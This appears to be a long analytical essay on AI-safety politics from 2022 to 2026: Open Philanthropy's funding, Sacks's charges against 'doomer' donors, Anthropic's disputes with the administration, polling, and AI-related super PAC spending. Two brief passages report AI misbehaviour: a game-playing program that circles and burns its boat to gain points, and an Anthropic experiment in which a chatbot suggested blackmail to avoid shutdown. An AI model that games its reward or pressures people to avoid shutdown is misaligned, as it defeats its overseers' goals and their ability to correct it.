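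A grantmaker warned Green-Lowe that groups would game explicit targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings if meetings earned points. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total if they explained why. That answer is reasonable for routine services but less convincing for lobbying, where one conversation with the right legislator can matter more than everything else a group does. Green-Lowe also had an obvious interest in the matter, and a formal scoring system might well have rejected his center too.

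Green-Lowe didn't allege party bias, but his criticism is relevant to the dispute about conservatives. If people from one social circle judge applications informally, they will probably find it easier to trust applicants who talk and think as they do, and few conservatives belong to that circle. A new conservative group would also struggle to show a record of success at similar projects, because so few exist. Staff could honestly conclude that hardly any right-of-center proposals met their standard, even if the standard was part of the problem. Written scores wouldn't remove this bias, but they would make it easier for others to detect.

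The commenter who had proposed counting Republican staff also complained of an "intellectual monoculture" around Open Philanthropy. The commenter said Open Philanthropy had discouraged people it considered too inexperienced from explaining the danger of superhuman AI directly to policymakers, and that people close to it felt pressure to check with others before saying anything bold. The commenter doubted that anyone very close to Open Philanthropy would have organized the 2023 statement on extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which organized it, was receiving large grants from Open Philanthropy at the time, which weakens the example. The commenter conceded that this caution had probably stopped some people from doing harm.

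### The complaint about the abundance conference

Other effective altruists had the opposite worry, that the funder was getting too close to the right. In 2025 Open Philanthropy started a program called Abundance and Growth, which supports housing reform and research into better ways of funding science. "Abundance" is the name of a mostly liberal movement that wants government to make it easier to build homes and infrastructure and to do science. That September Open Philanthropy co-sponsored Abundance 2025, a conference in Washington.

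One forum member called the sponsorship unwise because a panel at the conference included Charles Lehman, who works at a conservative think tank and had championed what he called "deportation abundance". The member thought EA should be wary of political risks after the collapse of FTX. The member also wrote at first that Open Philanthropy had sponsored WelcomeFest, another political conference, but soon corrected the mistake.

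The main reply was that anyone who wants to change American policy has to deal with Republicans, some of whom will hold views that many effective altruists find offensive. Lehman was also a poor representative of the movement, since he had called the book that popularized it "fundamentally misguided". The critic accepted much of this but was concerned that conservative think tanks like the Foundation for American Innovation, where Samuel Hammond works, were probably speeding up the AI race. The foundation was one of the conference's 15 co-hosts.

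Many conservatives who take AI seriously want the United States to build it faster. A funder will find few conservatives who share its fears about AI, but if it supports a wider range, it may end up paying for the acceleration it considers dangerous. Muehlhauser's team was looking for conservative projects that reduced catastrophic risk, a much smaller group than conservative projects about AI.

Members also questioned whether the abundance program was worth the money. One doubted that a program with a claimed social return of $14.40 per dollar in the United States could compete with the best global health charities. Berger had explained that the program raised Good Ventures' spending in the area only modestly, from about $15 million to $20 million a year, and that other donors supplied the rest. Another member defended the program partly because it might give the Democratic Party better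 ideas and help the party win elections, though he hoped it would improve the Republicans too. Open Philanthropy hadn't given this reason, but a critic on the right could easily quote it as Open Philanthropy's own.

The sponsorship shows that in 2025 Open Philanthropy was willing to be publicly associated with an event that featured a controversial conservative speaker. It doesn't refute Habryka, because a different program made the decision, which concerned housing and science policy. Sponsoring a conference that conservatives attend is also a much smaller commitment than paying a conservative group's salaries for several years.

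## The claim that donors manufactured public fear of AI

Some insiders complained that Open Philanthropy kept its distance from the American right. By late 2025, people on the right were accusing it of manufacturing public fear of AI. In a post on X that November, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that Americans distrusted AI because a few billionaires had paid to frighten them. He called the groups they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump's administration returned to the theme in autumn 2026.

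Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes her map of the field, which includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a small group of donors in effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. By her count, they gave more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. She concluded that the movement was top-down, not grassroots.

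Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed "propaganda money" for the difference.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. The spokesperson added that AI "also poses some unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum agreed, and that Open Philanthropy supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. These comments respond to the suggestion that the organization dislikes technology, but they don't address Weiss-Blatt's total or what effect the money had on public opinion.

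### The clash between Sacks and Anthropic

Sacks had been arguing with Anthropic since the month before. On 13 October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes. But when people look closely at AI, Clark wrote, they find "a real and mysterious creature".

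Clark expected AI to keep improving quickly and was optimistic that people could make it work for them. But he was also "deeply afraid", partly because developers struggle to specify what they want. In 2016 OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it kept circling and setting the boat on fire instead of finishing the race, because that scored more points. Clark also worried that AI was starting to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

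Clark wanted people in the field to tell the public what worried them, and observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could see this as a plan to scare people into accepting regulation. But he also thought his colleagues should spend less time promoting their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labor groups and religious leaders, whose concerns might be quite different.

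Sacks replied the next day, accusing Anthropic of having a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, joined in. According to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Krishnan argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry about losing influence. He also accused them of using California to "sneak in" AI laws for the whole country.

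Krishnan's description is partly true of the Biden years, when people from CSET held senior White House jobs. But it leaves out Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, the Republican offices that hosted Horizon fellows, and the left-wing researchers who had been among the movement's harshest critics. Whether people in the movement lean left is a separate question.

Sacks also criticized Anthropic for hiring from the Biden administration. Besides Tarun Chhabra, The Daily Beast named Ben Buchanan and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, added Joel Meyer from the Department of Homeland Security and two more former National Security Council staff. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hires had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. By June 2025, after months of searching,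 Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job.

The accusation became more elaborate in 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026) connected the hires to investor Marc Andreessen's claim that, under Biden administration policy, AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) provides better evidence. Government documents show that Jason Matheny, while in the Biden White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET under the law that lets agencies borrow staff from nonprofits. Moskovitz's money had funded CSET, and he had invested in Anthropic.

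The same people and the same funding do appear repeatedly. But Matheny left the White House in June 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. He more likely hired Buchanan because they had worked together and had similar views on AI than to help a young company.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. He compared the transparency rules Anthropic wanted to labels on food and medicine, and said early openness could help AI avoid the restrictive regulation the nuclear industry had faced.

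A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive gave a longer answer. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made these points:

- Anthropic had hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and senior former Trump officials sat on its advisory council.
- It had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War.
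- Its disagreement over Trump's budget bill concerned only the ban on state AI laws.
- It preferred a national standard to state laws and had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was too slow.
- A study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found its main model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

The last point was a response to the accusation that Anthropic made "woke AI", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains. Amodei's list makes it hard to argue that Anthropic opposed the administration on everything. His evidence on hiring is less convincing, because he didn't say how many people from each party the company had hired or how senior they were.

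Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His investment firm owned a stake in Anthropic, and Sacks attacked Hoffman for funding legal campaigns against Trump. Hoffman's support can't have helped Anthropic look neutral. In December Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and senators from both parties (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

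### The regulatory capture argument

Sacks's argument could hold even if Anthropic is sincere. He expected its proposals to create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", as MRC Free Speech America reported. Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one, which is a bigger share of the small company's revenue.

Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller developers of the most advanced models still have some reporting duties. But the heaviest requirements apply only to large companies.

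If the full requirements cost $5 million a year, a company just over the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, would pay about 0.07 percent. A growing company would be at a disadvantage once it crossed the threshold, but probably not a large one. SB 53's requirements are also fairly light, so the law is a poor example of a moat.

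The accusation fits Anthropic's later proposals better. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company proposed letting the government block advanced models that failed independent safety tests. This is close to the permission system Sacks had warned about. Penalties would depend on global revenue, so the biggest firms would pay most, but newcomers could still find the tests harder to get through. Sacks responded by citing Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, as a sign of what America's rivals would do while the US built an approval process.

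A rule can also benefit a company and still be a good idea. Gizmodo, which was very critical of Sacks, conceded that regulatory capture in AI is a real concern. That concern is a reason to look closely at how a rule treats small companies, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger behind the rule is real.

Amodei's history is some evidence that he believes what he says. He was advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk in 2015, six years before he had an AI company to protect. He could still have become less objective since then.

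AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* repeats the left's charge that talk of extinction serves the big AI companies, and compares their executives to tobacco executives. Like Sacks's accusation, the argument relies on who benefits from public fear, which is weak evidence of who caused that fear.

### What the $1 billion paid for

Weiss-Blatt's total is plausible, but Fortune's article doesn't specify which years the total covers, and the cutoff makes a big difference. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, while the Associated Press reported more than $580 million for its AI safety work by November 2025. Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper in 2021. Adding that gift to the Associated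 Press figure brings the total above $1 billion, but includes money the institute has not spent.

If the total covers roughly a decade, it averages about $100 million a year. Much of that money, including Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and CSET and its large grants for technical research, did not pay for publicity.

Campaigns aimed at ordinary people are recent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that for a decade the movement's donors had focused on persuading elite institutions. The Future of Life Institute started a program for online creators only in 2025. The program has funded 30 projects, with planned spending of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration on YouTube, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026.

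Weiss-Blatt does have direct evidence that a donor paid for coordinated messaging. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes technology companies. The grant's stated purpose included "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, appears in a 2026 documentary about AI as someone between the optimists and the pessimists, and Weiss-Blatt reasonably thinks viewers should have known about the grant.

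Donors also pay for journalism. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, criticizes the Tarbell Center. The center funds reporting on AI, paying an average of more than $7,600 per article, and gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Its grants probably lead to more articles about AI's dangers than newspapers would otherwise publish, even if nobody tells reporters what to write.

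Some of the publicity is exaggerated. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told a Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and then it got 10 million views. Weiss-Blatt objects that accounts of the blackmail result tend to leave out that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts to produce it.

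AI companies have far more money for persuasion, although a fair comparison is difficult. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $28 billion on sales and marketing in 2024, and Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, but both sums cover much more than AI. The political committee described in Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* is a closer comparison. It launched with about as much money as the donors Weiss-Blatt describes gave in an average year. Supporters of the industry also pay influencers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a WIRED report that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat.

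### Did the money change public opinion?

Sacks's poll figures match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos. When Ipsos asked the same question in late 2021, 78 percent of respondents in China and 35 percent in the United States thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The gap was 43 points before ChatGPT and 44 points in 2024. Americans became slightly more positive over that period, while the donors were giving more money.

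The comparison with other countries doesn't support Sacks's claim either. In 2024 only 40 percent of Canadian and 36 percent of Dutch respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, though the donors' work wasn't centered in either country. In Indonesia and Thailand, more than three quarters did. People in fast-growing Asian economies may expect more from new technology. Ipsos's Chinese respondents were also more urban and educated than the country's population as a whole, and Chinese media can't freely criticize government priorities.

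The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its results are better evidence for Sacks:

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | Release of ChatGPT, two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction |
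| August 2024 | 51% | Campaign over SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 50% | Repeal of Biden's executive order |

Concern rose by 14 points in the months when safety groups published their two famous letters. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe make people more worried about it, so the letters may have contributed. But millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time in those months, and the news was full of stories about cheating and lost jobs. The poll can't separate these causes. Concern then stayed level for two years while grants kept growing, which one would not expect if money were driving concern.

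When Pew asked worried Americans in 2021 what concerned them about AI, 19 percent mentioned lost jobs, 16 percent mentioned surveillance, hacking or privacy, and fewer than 10 percent mentioned AI becoming too powerful. In 2023, 70 percent of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

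The movement's own message tests support his view. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. An applicant for funding on Manifund, a grant platform used by safety groups, complained of a "mobilization gap", with no mass demonstrations and little pressure on policymakers.

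One of Weiss-Blatt's own conclusions is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Reletter's *AI PANIC* lists a 2026 issue of her newsletter, "Study: The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", which describes years of extinction messages that failed to resonate. If those messages failed, they can't be the main reason Americans distrust AI. She also acknowledges that Stop AI, one of the most alarmist groups, is a small group of volunteers without a rich donor.

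Human extinction from AI became a mass concern in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that an online panic followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and that millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of catastrophe. No donor's advertising campaign had achieved anything similar. But donors had supported research and debate about extinction for years, and people might have been less receptive to the post without that work.

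Others have blamed foreign propaganda for opposition to AI. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that X had found 200 suspected Chinese accounts trying to turn Americans against data centers, 0.1 percent of the 200,000 suspected accounts X had identified. As with the donors, it is much easier to show that somebody tried to influence opinion than that they succeeded.

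### The complaint that effective altruists were too mild

Eliezer Yudkowsky had almost the opposite complaint, that effective altruists described the danger too mildly. He believes that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, everyone will die. By his account, a typical effective altruist says instead that superintelligence might kill everyone, that the chance is worryingly high, and that the world isn't prepared. He thought they chose this message largely because of what they felt able to say in polite company.

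Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy replied on the EA Forum, speaking only for himself. His own reasoning since 2010 had led him to think that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose most of their power. He was less sure when he also considered other people's views and past cases. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how confident anyone could be about future technology that nobody yet understood, and less about what was socially acceptable to say.

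Muehlhauser wanted people who agreed with Yudkowsky to argue their case loudly, because he considered a lack of political will the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he expected public argument to have a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He credited most concrete progress, such as government AI safety institutes and chip export controls, to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view.

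Yudkowsky's complaint is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy ran a campaign to terrify the public, and Muehlhauser's preference for quiet policy work fits where most of the money went. But critics could more reasonably object that Open Philanthropy's statement to Fortune mentioned "unprecedented risks" alongside AI's enormous benefits, while Muehlhauser, one of its senior staff, thought a disaster for nearly everyone was quite possible and perhaps likely. He gave that answer openly, but on a forum that few members of the public read.

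## Election spending from 2022 to 2026

Most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed went to charities, which are legally barred from supporting candidates. Electing politicians who worried about catastrophes therefore required super PACs and donors to fund them. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the first person in effective altruism to try this on a large scale, and his stated cause was pandemic prevention, not AI.

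### Sam Bankman-Fried's donations in 2022

Bankman-Fried gave about $27 million to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent mainly in Democratic primaries and said it was looking for champions of pandemic prevention. The PAC spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who was running for a new House seat in Oregon and had never held office. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at CSET, but he campaigned mainly on preventing the next pandemic. His rivals made this spending a campaign issue. On 17 May 2022 he lost the primary to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who got about twice as many votes.

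Bankman-Fried's publicly reported donations for the 2022 elections came to about $40 million, nearly all of it for Democrats and their allies. About two thirds of the money went to Protect Our Future, which was officially focused on pandemics, and almost none of the total was visibly related to AI.

Bankman-Fried also gave secretly. After FTX collapsed, he told an interviewer that he had given Republicans about as much as Democrats but had hidden the Republican donations because he expected reporters to react badly. His colleague Ryan Salame gave more than $20 million, mostly to Republicans, and another colleague, Nishad Singh, gave millions to Democrats and liberal groups. Both later pleaded guilty to campaign finance offenses. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations, partly to win cryptocurrency rules that would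 help FTX. They dropped the campaign finance charge against him because of the terms of his extradition, but a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy.

His reputation as a Democratic donor was misleading because he had hidden most of the money he gave to Republicans. None of this money came from Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna donated to Democrats separately. Open Philanthropy was connected to this spending through people like Flynn, who had worked at a think tank it funded.

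### Leading the Future and Public First

AI became a major subject of election spending in August 2025, when technology investors announced Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and share David Sacks's approach to regulation. Its backers wanted federal law to preempt stronger state AI laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's federal filings, they modeled the network on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and shared a strategist with it. The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones.

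Four people supplied more than 90 percent of the $80.8 million that these committees reported raising. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed a total of more than $140 million. That total may include unpaid pledges, or money for an affiliated 501(c)(4) group that doesn't disclose its donors.

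Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, set up a rival network to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Its parent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group. The network also has a main super PAC called Public First, a Democratic arm called Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican arm called Defending Our Values PAC. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

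Federal filings show how much each network spent on advertising and other direct efforts to support or oppose congressional candidates. The Public First figures run to 1 December and come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its page on Public First's Republican arm, *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent by the Democratic arm | $18.5M | $18.5M |
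| Spent on the Republican side | $18.8M | $7.9M |
| Part of the Democratic total spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8.2M against him | More than $13M for him |
| Democratic total without that primary | $10.3M | Less than $5.5M |

Public First put 70 percent of its spending on the Democratic side, but most of that money went to Bores's race in New York, which a Democrat was certain to win in November. Outside that race, its Republican arm spent more than its Democratic one. The two sides are roughly even if one adds $3 million that the network passed to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future spent nearly two thirds of its money outside the Bores race on Republicans, and the only candidate it opposed was a Democrat.

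Both networks say they spent more than these filings show. Public First says it spent over $63 million, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The higher totals probably include state races and issue advertisements. For instance, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

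Public First chose candidates and messages that suited each party. Its first advertisements, described in Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, supported two Republicans and did not rely on the idea that AI might kill everyone. Those for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, praised her work on children's online safety, and those for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska praised his support for keeping AI chips from China.

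Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who in 2023 had dismissed existential risk as science fiction, was one of Public First's main Democratic beneficiaries. A Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help her defeat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, in March 2026. Protect Our Future had spent about $1 million on Foushee in 2022, when Allam was also her main opponent. Foushee now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so Public First had a reason to support her even if she didn't share all its fears. A progressive could still reasonably complain that money connected to AI safety had twice helped defeat the same left-wing candidate.

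### What Anthropic and its staff gave

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Bloomberg, The Washington Post and other news organizations assumed that the money would help elect candidates. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had prohibited this. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Anthropic and Public First Action had both benefited from the impression that a very rich company was paying for the campaign.

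Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any federal, state or local election. There is a real difference between public education and election spending, but it is smaller than it sounds. Public First Action ran an advertisement that called Representative Josh Gottheimer the kind of leader New Jersey needs and urged people to phone him about AI safeguards. The advertisement could count as education because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

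Restricted gifts can also allow a group to spend more on elections. Lawyers generally take the tax rules to mean that a 501(c)(4) group must spend less than half its money on elections. A group with $40 million from ordinary donors could therefore spend just under $20 million on candidates. If a company such as Anthropic then gave it another $40 million for education only, the limit would double, and the group could spend almost all of the original $40 million on candidates.

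By 30 September, six Anthropic employees had personally donated about $3.2 million to the main Public First super PAC, almost two thirds of what it had raised. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026). Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher there, gave $600,000 across the network's three super PACs. Transformer also lists donors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, though most of them gave far less. In April, Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Each employee can contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

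The named donors account for only a small part of Public First's election money. Not counting transfers between the three super PACs, about four fifths of what they had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Carson told the Associated Press that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's first gift. The federal filings don't identify those organizations or show whether Coefficient Giving or any of its donors were among them.

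Even Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, has objected to this secrecy in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It also pointed out that the other side is not fully open. The Brockmans gave personally, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. Federal law bars the AI company Perplexity from election spending because it is a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

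Secrecy about donors makes it easier for critics to speculate. The Stanford Review presented the Democratic arm as part of a coordinated network of effective altruists and wrote that its parent, Public First Action, was "primarily funded by Anthropic". The Review was right that most of the Democratic arm's money came from the parent, but Anthropic's $40 million was at most about 40 percent of what Public First Action had raised by July, and none of it could go to candidates. Public First could answer the Review's other claims much better if it published its donors.

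### Alex Bores's primary in New York

Alex Bores, a state assemblymember and the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI, ran in 2026 for a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan. He promised mandatory safety tests for the most advanced models and plans for a possible "kill switch". Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to make an example of him. Fairshake had done the same to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, spending more than $40 million to defeat him, and other politicians took notice.

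Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main sums spent by outside groups and donors:

| Source | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8M |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher, his main rival | At least $10M |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | More than $13M |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3M |
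| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5M |

Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. Groups that favored AI regulation spent more than twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Much of their money arrived late, partly in reaction to the attacks. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to "make examples" of candidates like Bores.

Opponents mostly attacked Bores as Anthropic's candidate. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, accused the company, its investors and "dark-money groups" of spending millions to send him to Congress. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores at a debate that he was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Leading the Future's advertisements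 also criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with government immigration contracts, although he said he had quit over the immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future.

Effective altruism played a smaller part. Neither account of the race describes an advertisement about it, though opponents could have made one, because DREAM NYC's backers included people with ties to the movement. "Anthropic's candidate" was probably a more useful attack in a Democratic primary, where voters already distrusted corporate money and few knew much about effective altruism. The attack was partly wrong, because Anthropic had barred its own gifts from election use. But its employees and investors were paying to elect Bores.

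Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June by about four points, 35 percent to 39. His loss is weak evidence that the industry's money defeated him. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul had endorsed him. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. The attacks had brought him national attention and new donors, and may have helped him as much as they hurt him.

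The result wasn't much of a policy victory for the industry either, since Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and promised to back a national moratorium on building data centers. Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take orders from either of them. His remark suggests that a safety group's spending can look to voters like another AI company's attempt to buy a seat.

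Leading the Future lost some donor support because of the campaign. After OpenAI employees protested, Greg Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only prominent Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October.

### The November elections

Public First supported Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in California, and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law and defeated a Republican incumbent there. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though two of those 48 races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates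 in general elections and claimed wins by people they had helped in primaries.

The most expensive exception was Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Leading the Future's network spent about $5.2 million supporting her, much of it through a new committee that supported data centers, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had won by 18 points. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races that had been called by the next morning and found that the side supported by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine. But her total mostly reflects cryptocurrency spending, including $64 million in Ohio in a failed attempt to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

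Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed may not support the AI policies it wants. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose, and Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat on whom it spent $1.1 million, wants federal "guardrails". A super PAC cannot force the politicians it helps elect to follow its positions. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress to fear their voters on this issue more than industry money.

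Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. These results don't show that AI decided the election. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reported that the economy was the top issue for most voters, followed by the state of democracy. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran.

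The results tied criticism of the AI industry more closely to the Democratic Party. Democrats campaigned against data centers and technology billionaires, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech. According to UA.News, the Democrats Public First supported did better than the Republicans it supported, several of whom lost. In a year when Democrats did well, that would probably have happened even if the network had treated the parties identically. Public First now has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it spent money to elect. It still needs Republican support because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats had secured 54 seats, with Alaska undecided.

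### Leicht's warning and the stock listings

Anton Leicht, who had criticized safety groups for attacking Lori Trahan's compromise bill, worries about the effects of much larger spending. Staff at AI companies are about to become very rich, and many of them think the government is handling AI badly. But only a few advocacy groups have the political staff, super PACs and contacts needed to spend large sums. Leicht argues that if the money goes to those few, it will be conspicuous enough to unite opponents and make voters suspicious. He thinks it could also make politicians avoid AI altogether, and says heavy spending by the industry has already had that effect on some candidates.

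He also describes how the problem reinforces itself. The largest groups build contacts and a record of results, which help them raise more money. They also stay tied to their existing allies, as they were when they rejected Trahan's bill. A politician who fears advanced AI but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or state laws may expect attack ads instead of help. A donor with similar views must either fund a strategy they think is wrong or give nothing.

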